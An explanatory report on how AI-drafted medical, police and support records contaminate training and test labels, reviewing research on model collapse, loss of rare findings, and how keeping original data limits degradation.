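# AI-Written Institutional Records as Training and Test Labels

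## How a machine-written record becomes a label

Hospitals, police forces, social services and support desks keep written records of their cases, such as visit notes, diagnosis codes, incident reports and tickets. Developers reuse these records in bulk to train and test machine-learning models. A model typically learns from examples that are each paired with an answer, called a label, and the label very often comes from a record written for another purpose. For example, a chest X-ray is labeled "pneumonia" because a radiologist's report mentions pneumonia. Developers then test the finished model by comparing its answers with labels of the same kind that are treated as correct, called the reference standard or ground truth.

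All this assumes that a person made the judgement in the record. That assumption is no longer safe, because large language models, programs that generate text by predicting likely continuations, now write the first draft of many notes, reports and codes. Such a record is AI-drafted, whether or not a person edits it afterwards. Label contamination occurs when labels that a model wrote or influenced are mixed with labels that developers take for human judgement. A successor model trained on records made after an earlier model came into use then learns partly from machine output, while its developers believe it learns from doctors or police officers. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

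### From the consulting room to the dataset

For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) spent 16 hours observing consultations around a National Health Service pilot in the English Midlands. In the routine they describe, the doctor greets the patient, asks for consent and switches on an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the conversation and drafts the note. The doctor mostly doesn't type during the consultation. Afterwards, the doctor stops the recording, reads the draft and corrects it. A scribe inside the electronic health record can put the text there directly, but with a stand-alone tool on a phone, the doctor has to copy and paste it.

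*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains to clinicians the stages of computation that turn a conversation into a draft note. A microphone picks up the sound and the device converts it into numbers. Speech recognition turns the numbers into a transcript and assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, following instructions about format. Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so information lost early is usually lost for good. If the doctor sees a rash but never mentions it aloud, it does not reach the note. If the software assigns the doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the note may list chest pain as a symptom the patient reported, and the sentence will read normally. Kuhn argues that the draft is a reconstruction of the visit, and that its fluency may discourage the scrutiny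 it needs. The tool can also change the visit itself, as clinicians in the English pilot had to adjust how they spoke so that it would capture their reasoning.

Once the doctor signs the note, nobody who was in the room needs to be involved again. A clerk or a coding program uses the note to assign diagnosis codes for billing. Perhaps two years later, a research team searches the database for the pneumonia code, or runs a text-extraction program over the notes, and records the results as a column of ones and zeros. Most of the rows go into a training set and the rest into a test set. Nobody can tell from the column whether a "1" began as the doctor's own conclusion or as a phrase from the language model.

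In radiology the chain is shorter. A model drafts a report, a radiologist edits and signs it, and a labelling program extracts the findings and attaches them to the image. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient with a subtle pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) who repeatedly gets AI-assisted reports of "no acute findings". Extraction software commonly treats a finding the report doesn't mention as absent from the patient, so the pneumothorax is labelled as zero and the successor model learns that such an image is normal.

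Police work could produce the same sequence. A body camera records a street stop, a program drafts the narrative from the audio, the officer corrects and signs it, and a clerk assigns an offence category. That category may later be the target for a model that sorts incidents. At a support desk, the sequence can be shorter. A model suggests the category "billing error" for a customer's complaint, and an agent accepts it with one click. The model's exact text is then the label on the closed ticket, which helps to train the next version of the same model.

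### What a signature certifies

Institutions sometimes hire people to label cases afresh, but they mostly use records that already exist and have been paid for. He and colleagues could train models on 216,307 radiology reports; commissioning that many new readings would have taken far more work. People are also unlikely to be able to reread everything that AI scribes now produce. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, cite a single practice group whose scribes generated more than 2.5 million notes within a year.

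Records also have legal standing, which makes them look like a natural authority on what happened. Insurers pay claims based on them, and courts read them. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme Medicare, requires a signature from the doctor who provided or ordered the care. CMS (2022) tells doctors that they must still sign when a scribe makes the entry, but that "You don't need to document who transcribed the entry." LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that a later version of the guidance also requires a signature on records transcribed by artificial intelligence. According to *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, guidance from Noridian, a company that administers Medicare claims, the signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature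 Requirements* also lets doctors rely on a medical student's account of a visit if they review and verify it, without having to rewrite it.

These rules are sensible for paying bills, and they establish who is responsible for the note. They don't establish who formed the judgement in it, which a developer who later extracts labels from the note wants to know. The signature is the same whether the doctor had diagnosed pneumonia before opening the draft or approved the draft after a glance.

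This report therefore uses two terms. A human-attested record is one that a person has signed or approved, possibly after seeing an AI draft. An independent human label comes from a person who saw no AI draft or suggestion for that case. Independence doesn't guarantee quality, since a tired radiologist working alone can miss a fracture that a signed AI draft would have included. But the errors in an independent label have a different origin, which matters a great deal when the label is used to test a model.

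### Written labels, anchored labels and altered outcomes

A model can affect labels by writing them. When an AI scribe's sentence remains in the signed note, or a coding program's suggestion is accepted unchanged, the label extracted from the record is machine output attributed to a human.

A model's suggestion can also sway the person who writes the record, an effect called anchoring. A radiologist who types every word of a report after seeing a model's "no acute findings" may look less carefully at the edge of the lung. A program that searches for machine-written text would find none in that report, yet the label may differ from the one the radiologist would have given alone.

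The model's advice can also change the event being recorded. Suppose a program warns that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the staff give antibiotics in time to prevent it. The record correctly shows no sepsis, but a successor model that trains on it may learn that similar patients are safe without treatment. This problem is common wherever people act on predictions. The dispute over AI-drafted records, however, is mainly about written and anchored labels, where the entry itself may be wrong.

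These are harder to tell apart in real data than to define. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared outpatient notes from visits with and without scribes. Notes from AI-scribed visits contained more psychiatric symptoms, but the odds of a psychiatric intervention (a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription) were 17% lower than in unscribed visits of the same period (adjusted odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Visits with a human scribe showed no clear difference from unscribed visits (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11). The doctors may have acted differently, the notes may have captured their actions differently, or the doctors may have used the AI scribe for different patients. The study reports an association and doesn't establish which explanation is right. Any of them is a problem for someone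 extracting labels from the notes, because the frequency of a label varies with the scribe used.

### Why the kind of error matters

Human-written records have always contained errors. Doctors copy old text forward and clerks pick the wrong code, and Togunwa and Platt say that AI-drafted records must be compared with this imperfect baseline. A critic of AI-drafted records therefore has to show more than that the drafts contain mistakes, and much depends on how those mistakes are distributed.

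If 1,000 patients all have pneumonia, 50 of them with an unusual presentation, and 5% of their labels are wrong, the effect on a model depends on where the errors fall. With random label noise, only about two or three of the 50 unusual patients have the wrong label. A model that learns the most frequent answer for each kind of patient still learns the right one, and more data of the same quality reinforces it. If the error is systematic and all 50 wrong labels fall on the unusual patients, the labels are still 95% correct overall, but the model learns the wrong answer for that presentation, and more data from the same source reinforces the mistake.

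Togunwa and Platt suspect that scribes make the errors in records more systematic. They argue that AI errors may be more uniform from one visit to the next than clinicians' errors, and harder to notice. They cite research that found speech recognition error rates twice as high for Black speakers, so errors would be concentrated in particular groups of patients. Errors could also be systematic because a few products dominate the market. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors (2026)* found that DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of scribe implementations among hospitals that use Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health record software. A recurring error in one of these products could affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, while a doctor's recurring error affects only that doctor's patients.

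From this, Togunwa and Platt conclude more broadly that scribes are a form of data infrastructure, and that treating them as office tools misses most of their effect. They call the step from conversation to record the "first mile" of documentation. Disease registries, quality measures, billing, decision-support alerts and predictive models all draw on the records made at this step. They follow the sociologist Susan Leigh Star in describing infrastructure as something that blends into daily work, builds on older systems and inherits their limits, passes its changes on to whatever connects to it, and is noticed mainly when it fails. A scribe fits this description fairly well. Its draft becomes "the note", it inherits the existing templates and billing logic, and a small shift in its phrasing can change a quality dashboard that no one associates with speech recognition. They add that a later,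 better model will not undo the choices a hospital has already built its workflow around.

Togunwa and Platt make a conceptual argument and present no new measurements. Their main example of downstream damage is a commercial sepsis model that performed poorly at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They link the failure to data drift and variable documentation, and concede that scribes did not cause it. On this evidence, the idea that AI errors are more uniform remains a well-motivated guess. The argument does show why label quality needs checking, because most studies of scribes measure whether doctors save time, and that can happen while the labels get worse.

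### How much of the record machines now draft

Estimates of hospital AI adoption vary with the kind of AI surveyed. He et al. cite a finding that 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2024. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, that figure comes from a survey of 2,174 non-federal acute care hospitals between April and September 2024, and another 24.7% planned to adopt generative AI within twelve months. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from ASTP, the federal office for health information technology, reports higher figures of 71% in 2024 and 66% in 2023. Those figures count predictive models, the kind that alter outcomes, so they don't measure how many hospitals use AI to write notes.

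The study of Epic hospitals put scribe adoption at 62.6% in June 2025, or 1,744 of 2,784 hospitals. It counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had a scribe or was still installing one, so the share with a working scribe was probably lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a market-research survey of 120 health systems that found 68% using AI for note-taking and 36% for coding. The coding figure matters because a billing code can become a label with no further extraction.

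Doctors report lower rates of AI use than hospitals do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February, 30% of physicians used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21%. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found that 29% used voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of the physicians in a Doximity survey used AI daily, but that includes looking up medical literature.

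Australian surveys disagree more sharply. Wisbey (2025), in *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year*, reports a poll in which the share of general practitioners using AI scribes rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* found that 18.7% of 1,535 GPs used them, and attributes the gap to different definitions of use.

For a dataset, the share of notes drafted by AI matters more than the share of institutions that have adopted scribes, and it can be much lower. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology (2026)* followed one academic health system that gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on January 15, 2025. By March 31, 20.1% of visit notes included scribed text. In a later multisite study, summarised in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation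 time*, only 32% of scribe users turned the scribe on for at least half of their visits. A hospital that has adopted scribes may therefore hold mostly human-written notes, with the share of machine drafts varying by doctor, clinic and month.

There are four main views on how such a mixture will affect successor models. He et al. expect model collapse, in which models lose variety over repeated rounds of training, starting with rare conditions. Others think collapse depends on machine text replacing the older records, and that keeping those records and adding to them will limit the damage. A third group worries more about particular mistakes, which a successor model can learn from its labels, repeat and make worse. A fourth group thinks signed AI drafts are good enough to use as they are, given how many errors doctors make when they write the notes themselves.

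## The case that rare conditions disappear from successor models

He and colleagues argue that AI-drafted records are most dangerous for patients with rare conditions. A language model tends to produce likely wording, so its drafts mention unusual findings somewhat less often than doctors would. A successor model trained on those drafts learns the lower frequency and reduces it further. Each report may look acceptable, since "no acute findings" is correct for many patients. The loss shows up only across thousands of records, and after enough rounds nobody could recover the missing cases from them. The conditions affected are also those for which a diagnostic model would be most useful, because doctors rarely need help with the conditions they see every day.

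### How repeated training loses rare cases

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of its data, meaning the improbable cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Both result from three kinds of error that build up from one model to the next. The first is sampling error, since a finite dataset may contain no example of a rare case. Second, a model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to the heights of adults and toddlers together. Third, training may settle on a poor fit even when the model is capable of a good one.

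Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose one record in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model learns every frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 new records, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A successor trained only on those records would then give the disease a probability of zero, and no later model could bring it back. Even if the disease appears in the first set of new records, it can disappear from the next. Shumailov and colleagues show that a chain of models trained this way always ends up producing identical records. The chance that a particular kind of record is the one that remains equals its original share, which is 1 in 10,000 for this disease.

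Measurements narrow in a similar way. Suppose a hospital measures potassium in the blood of 100 patients and summarises the results with a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. The curve has a mean and a variance, which describes its spread. A program draws 100 imaginary patients from the curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the new variance as the old one multiplied by a random factor:

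σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ × χ²ₙ₋₁ / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of patients, k is the round number, and χ²ₙ₋₁ is a random number that averages n − 1. The factor therefore averages 1, but the variance still tends to shrink over many rounds because the factors multiply. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves only 75% of the original variance. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that the expected standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero with probability 1, so all the imaginary patients end up with almost the same potassium level.

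Extreme patients disappear long before that. In a bell curve, about 27 patients in 10,000 lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation shrinks by 10% and the mean stays the same, only about 9 in 10,000 lie outside the original limits, a loss of two-thirds.

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a substitute for each passage, trained the next model on the substitutes, and repeated this. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, and training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. The increase was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. In one example where they kept none, the ninth-generation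 model responded to a prompt about church towers by writing about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

### Five generations of medical text

He and colleagues applied the same procedure to medicine. Their largest text experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports that radiologists at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center wrote between 2011 and 2016. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the real reports and had it write an equal number of new ones. For generation 1, they started again from the original GPT-2 and fine-tuned it only on the synthetic reports. They continued this way through generation 4. Because they reset the model each time, any decline must come from the data and not from training one model repeatedly.

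The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By generation 4, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the researchers checked, and the reports mostly mentioned pneumonia, effusion (excess fluid around the lungs) and enlarged hearts. In a smaller run on 790 clinical documents from several specialties, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222, and perplexity on real text rose from 17 to 787.

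Qwen3-8B, a newer model about 65 times the size of GPT-2, failed differently. The experiment used 1,000 records of glaucoma patients from a Beijing hospital, 800 of them for training. The model's output vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456 as irrelevant text appeared, while terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent. Monitoring vocabulary size alone would have made the model appear to be improving.

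One objection to these runs is that GPT-2 received only the heading "Findings" and made up the rest, whereas a hospital's drafting tool works from a real conversation or image. He and colleagues therefore ran two tests in which every generation received real inputs. In one, a larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from patients' actual diagnoses and medications. Useful instructions, such as when to return for a follow-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words.

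The other test used R2GenGPT, a model that writes reports from X-rays. Each generation trained on the same 9,781 real images, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. False reassurance rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, where false reassurance means a report of no acute findings for a patient with a critical abnormality. This is the best evidence for the view, because false reassurance increased even though every generation had real images of the abnormalities.

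Several figures from this test conflict, though. He and colleagues report in one place that detection of pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30%, and in another that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. The share of reports that call the image normal starts at 40.1% in the text and 60% in a caption, and ends at about 95% in both. That is hard to reconcile with 95% of reports detecting a pneumothorax. The scoring method may explain the conflict. To measure sensitivity, the team searched for keywords and checked the preceding 30 characters for a negation. In a stock sentence like "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" comes more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so a program like this could count the sentence as a pneumothorax diagnosis.

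The 40.3% false reassurance rate is presumably a share of all reports, because if 95% of all reports are normal, the rate among patients with abnormalities would have to be much higher. The researchers also say that their overall safety score fell by 70%, but the scores they list, 0.843 and 0.381, imply a fall of 55%. The reports clearly became repetitive and missed most abnormalities, but the exact rates are unreliable.

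A further experiment found the same narrowing in synthetic X-ray images, where the share of male patients rose from 53% to 70%. Diagnostic classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic images also did worse on real patients than classifiers trained on 5,000 real images, especially for lung lesions. But the study did not train a classifier on labels extracted from the collapsed reports, which is how hospital records usually enter a diagnostic model, so the reasonable inference that the missing findings would carry over into such a classifier remains untested.

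### Why the losses came so quickly

Sampling error alone cannot explain such large losses in four generations. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds a word survives grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurs in the original data. A finding in 1% of the 216,307 reports would occur about 2,160 times, so sampling error should take thousands of rounds to remove it. The bell curve also narrows slowly. Its expected standard deviation takes about 42 rounds to shrink by 10% with 100 patients, and about 2,100 rounds with 5,000 patients.

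The method used to choose each word is a more likely cause. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the developer decides how to choose among them. He and colleagues ran GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and excluded the least likely words. Suppose a report depends on a single choice between a normal and an abnormal word, and the model correctly gives the abnormal word a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, it writes that word only 0.14% of the time. The successor learns the lower rate and reduces it again. In a set of 216,307 reports, 2,163 abnormal ones would fall to about 300, then 18, then probably none.

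Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) measured the effect of this choice in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, on their own output for nine rounds, again with Wikipedia articles. When SmolLM2's words were sampled strictly according to their probabilities, its perplexity on real text rose only from 13.4 to 14.8. At a temperature of 0.9, perplexity rose to 23.7 and the diversity of the text fell by about 70%. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words, perplexity rose to 88.9. Both the X-ray experiment of He and colleagues and the original experiment of Shumailov and colleagues used beam search. Sampling strictly by probability did not protect GPT-2, whose perplexity rose from 29 to 59.

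So the speed of collapse depends partly on a setting that developers can change. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that sells a drafting tool has good reasons to prefer the most likely wording, and hospital drafts may have the same bias.

Rare findings can also go missing before a model has trained on any machine-written text. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, tested four existing systems that write reports from chest CT scans. The systems mentioned between 0% and 8.8% of the findings in the rarest quarter of conditions, compared with about 19% to 30% in the most common quarter. The researchers attribute this to small datasets in which most findings are absent from most scans, and to a training method that rewards fluent, generic text. If a hospital used such a tool and its radiologists didn't notice the omissions, even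 the first successor model would train on reports that lacked these findings. But the team also built a system that detects abnormalities before writing the report, and it found about 63% of the rare findings and 62% of the common ones. The omissions therefore come from particular designs, and most of them can be avoided.

### More synthetic data, or some real data

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2, starting from 5,000 real reports. The first generated more synthetic reports each round, up to 25,000 by generation 4. The second mixed real reports into every round. The third also filtered this mixture, keeping the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and the most unusual real reports. The baseline model, trained on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

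| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in output |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic reports, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic, with filter | 8.1 | 93 |

Extra synthetic reports did not prevent collapse. The researchers conclude that the extra reports made it worse, but the comparison is weak because the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209 and the larger set kept slightly more words. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that more data can help in theory. If the synthetic sample doubles in size every round, the error in estimating the mean of a Gaussian never exceeds twice the error from real data alone. Larger samples reduce sampling error, but if the model's choice of words is biased against rare findings, a larger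 sample has the same bias. This is consistent with the failure of the extra reports here.

Synthetic data can even add rare cases when developers produce it for that purpose. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model trained on both real and synthetic case reports. The real reports covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and the synthetic ones raised coverage to 32.84%. In the test with the least real data, adding synthetic reports improved diagnostic accuracy by 7.31 percentage points. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) found that models trained only on synthetic faces were competitive with models trained on real ones at recognising rare childhood diseases, though the benefit declined once the synthetic set grew too large. AI scribes, by contrast, draft notes for whoever comes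 to the clinic, and no one checks whether those notes cover enough unusual patients.

Real data helped far more than volume. With 25% real reports, perplexity was 8.2 instead of 211.5, and it fell to 6.8 with 50% and 6.2 with 75%. He and colleagues suggest that successor models may need at least 50% to 75% real data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that any fixed, nonzero share of real data prevents collapse in the Gaussian case, although the estimates improve more slowly when the share is small.

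The vocabulary figures are less encouraging. The model with 25% real data wrote only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 of the model with none. (The paper is also inconsistent about the starting vocabulary, giving 6,025 words in the text and 3,611 in a caption.) Perplexity and vocabulary can disagree because perplexity depends on the probabilities a model gives to real text, while vocabulary depends on what it writes. A model can give a rare word a realistic probability and still almost never write it at a low temperature. For hospital records, the written text matters more because the next developer will collect it. Filtering raised the vocabulary to 93 words, but it requires reports that developers know are real, and a database of signed notes may not show which ones are.

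Mixing in real data can also hide a loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on a mixture of fresh real examples and the previous model's output, some of it with added random noise. In a test with small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed pictures of other items into the "bag" category and scattered the real bags. Hospital datasets are much larger than the 128 training examples per round used in most of these experiments, but a hospital that counted only the reports that mention a pneumothorax could miss a similar change.

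### From the experiments to hospital records

*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) is named for a loop in which a hospital's models learn from unverified text that earlier models put into its records. Shih expects the loop to produce "Interpretative Drift", in which a model stops describing rare diseases even though patients still have them. In the paper's example, a future model reporting on a cancer scan correctly copies a measurement of 12.4 from a spot with high metabolic activity but describes the spot as normal when the cancer is progressing. The correct number makes the report look reliable, so a busy doctor may not question the rest.

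Shih calls this sequence speculative and says nobody has observed it at scale. The paper relies heavily on He and colleagues and adds no data, so it is not independent support. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) had already warned in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* that overuse of synthetic data might spread biases and make models degrade faster. Shih argues that the possible harm is serious enough to justify precautions now, and proposes a Data Purity Standard for tracking AI-assisted entries.

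The main gap in the experiments is that no model trained on drafts that doctors had corrected. He et al. did ask two physicians to edit 100 AI-written discharge summaries, covering 25 patients and four generations of models, without telling them which model had written which summary. Although the first model had trained on real summaries, the physicians changed 56.8% of its text. They changed 65.4% of the next model's text, and 87.6% on average for the last two. The researchers used these edits only to measure quality. In a hospital, the corrected version enters the record, and it would restore some of the missing findings before a successor model trained on that record.

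How much editing would help depends on how carefully doctors read. He et al. argue that people who are short of time will miss problems in fluent drafts. But their two physicians were told to make every summary acceptable and rewrote most of the bad ones, so the test provides little evidence of what a hurried doctor would miss. The quality of the drafts also weakens the comparison, because few hospitals would keep a tool whose drafts needed changes to more than half their text, and doctors may be less alert when most drafts are good.

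AI-written text can also add findings. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted unsupported diagnoses into real hospital records as tentative possibilities, then had language models summarise each patient's stay. The main model they tested repeated the inserted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated. The models read these records but were not trained on them, so the result doesn't contradict model collapse, but it suggests that errors in future records will not all lean towards "normal".

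The experiments that produced the largest losses also used replacement, in which new machine-written data displaces the old, so models after generation 0 trained on no human reports. Hospitals usually keep their old notes, and at the health system that gave all its clinicians a scribe at once, only about a fifth of new notes included scribed text. That is closer to the mixture with 75% real data than to the run with none, and other researchers have found less damage when the original records stay in the training data.

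## The case that keeping the old records limits the damage

Model collapse is much milder when developers add machine-written data to the original data instead of replacing it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared these two approaches, called accumulation and replacement, and argued that earlier studies had found collapse largely because they threw the original data away. Hospitals would get this benefit only if they reused their old notes to train new models, rather than just storing them.

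### Adding data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. Under replacement, the next model trained only on the new stories, and errors in predicting the original ones grew every round. Under accumulation, the next model trained on the original stories and all the generated ones so far, and errors stayed level or fell.

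Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore ran replacement again with machine-written collections that grew at the same rate. Errors still rose, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from a machine.)

A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight rounds. Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Errors rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender but no longer had glasses or accessories, even though photographs of people with glasses stayed in the training set. A rare finding could likewise disappear from AI-drafted reports even while old reports that mention it remain in the database.

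### Where the limit comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. Suppose a hospital uses *d* measurements, such as age and blood pressure, to predict how many days a patient will stay. It has records of T patients, and the lengths of stay contain random noise with variance σ². The first model's expected squared error is

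E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

This model then generates lengths of stay for the same patients, with fresh noise, and the hospital fits a second model. Under replacement, the hospital fits it only to the generated numbers. The second model inherits the first model's error and adds an equal amount of its own, so after n rounds the error is n × E₁.

Under accumulation, the dataset in round i consists of i equal batches. The older batches, taken together, would give the previous model again, and the new batch scatters randomly around that same model. The new model is therefore the previous one plus 1/i of the new batch's noise. Because the error is squared, a tenth of the noise adds only a hundredth of the error. The total after n rounds is

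Eₙ = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum stays below π²/6, about 1.64, however many terms it has. If developers discard the real data but make each synthetic set larger than the last, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and that sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic sets | Accumulation |
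|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, and the limit still holds. But the hospital's model is slightly worse than at the start, even though the hospital has a hundred times as much data. A hundred batches of real records would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting level.

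The proof also assumes that the noise averages zero, which isn't true of a drafting tool biased toward normal findings. Suppose 1% of a hospital's notes mention some finding, each model writes it half as often as it occurs in the training data, and doctors never add the missing mentions. If new notes replace the old ones, the rate falls to 0.002% after nine rounds. Keeping the old notes greatly slows the loss but doesn't stop it, with the rate falling to 0.35% after nine rounds and 0.11% after 99.

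*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves a harsher result for certain models that sample at too low a temperature, which makes them favour likely words. Their output narrows to a few types. The original dataset is kept, but machine output comes to dominate, so the information in the original is effectively lost. The result holds even if each round adds a limited amount of outside data.

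### What counts as collapse

Part of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some concern the average error on real data, which might rise a little, catastrophically or without limit. Others concern the range of the output: its variance shrinks, rare cases vanish, distinct categories blur together, or the model produces things that never occur in real data. Under another definition, a model has collapsed if additional data helps it less than it should.

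Two teams can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether it shows collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

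Schaeffer and colleagues also show that average error and lost variety can have different causes. When a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own output, the spread shrinks to nothing, but the average error grows because the centre of the curve drifts away from the true value. In the potassium example, a hospital would see the average of its imaginary patients drift, and could correct the drift without recovering any extreme patients.

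For a hospital, average error is a poor measure of how well a model handles rare conditions. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and a model misses every case, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* objects to averages for a different reason, which is that the theory often averages over many hypothetical sequences of models, while a developer trains only one sequence and depends on how that one turns out.

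Estimates of how much real data is needed also differ widely partly because studies define collapse differently. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) shows that one outside data point may be enough to avoid collapse in a family of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, acknowledges in its account of the work that these models differ from realistic neural networks. For medical reports, He and colleagues suggested 50% to 75% real data. One data point can keep a model's outputs from becoming identical, but a useful radiology report must meet a far higher standard. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the maximum safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, so a threshold from one kind of record may not suit another.

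Schaeffer and colleagues then ask which scenarios are realistic for the large models that companies train on web text. They expect computing power and the amount and quality of data to keep rising, and synthetic data to accumulate alongside real data as the real share falls. Under these conditions, they forecast that average error will not rise catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare cases and distinct categories, though they don't know how many or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the best-known defence of accumulation does not rule out the loss that He and colleagues fear most.

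### Why a small share can still matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. They find that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In their model, real labels follow one rule and synthetic labels follow another that is slightly wrong. For a large dataset with n records and d measurements, the error in their simplest case is approximately

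σ²d/n + p²c²

Here p is the synthetic share of the records, and c² is the average squared difference between the answers the two rules give. The term σ²d/n is ordinary sampling error. If 10% of the labels follow the wrong rule, the model ends up about a tenth of the way from the right rule to the wrong one, and squaring that gives 1% of c². Adding records from the same mixture shrinks the sampling error but not p²c², so the model converges on this compromise between the two rules rather than on the right one.

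A 1% share adds little error unless the dataset is very large. With 100 measurements, and σ² and c² both equal to 1, it adds an error of 0.0001, which is smaller than the sampling error until the dataset reaches a million records. But the added error grows with the square of the share. At the health system that equipped all its clinicians, roughly 20% of notes had scribed text. A 20% share adds an error of 0.04, which equals the sampling error at only 2,500 records.

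The experiments partly support the theory. Simple neural networks trained to read handwritten digits stopped improving when some of the labels were synthetic. GPT-2 models trained on partly synthetic children's stories improved more slowly with additional data, but Dohmatob and colleagues only predict that they would eventually level off.

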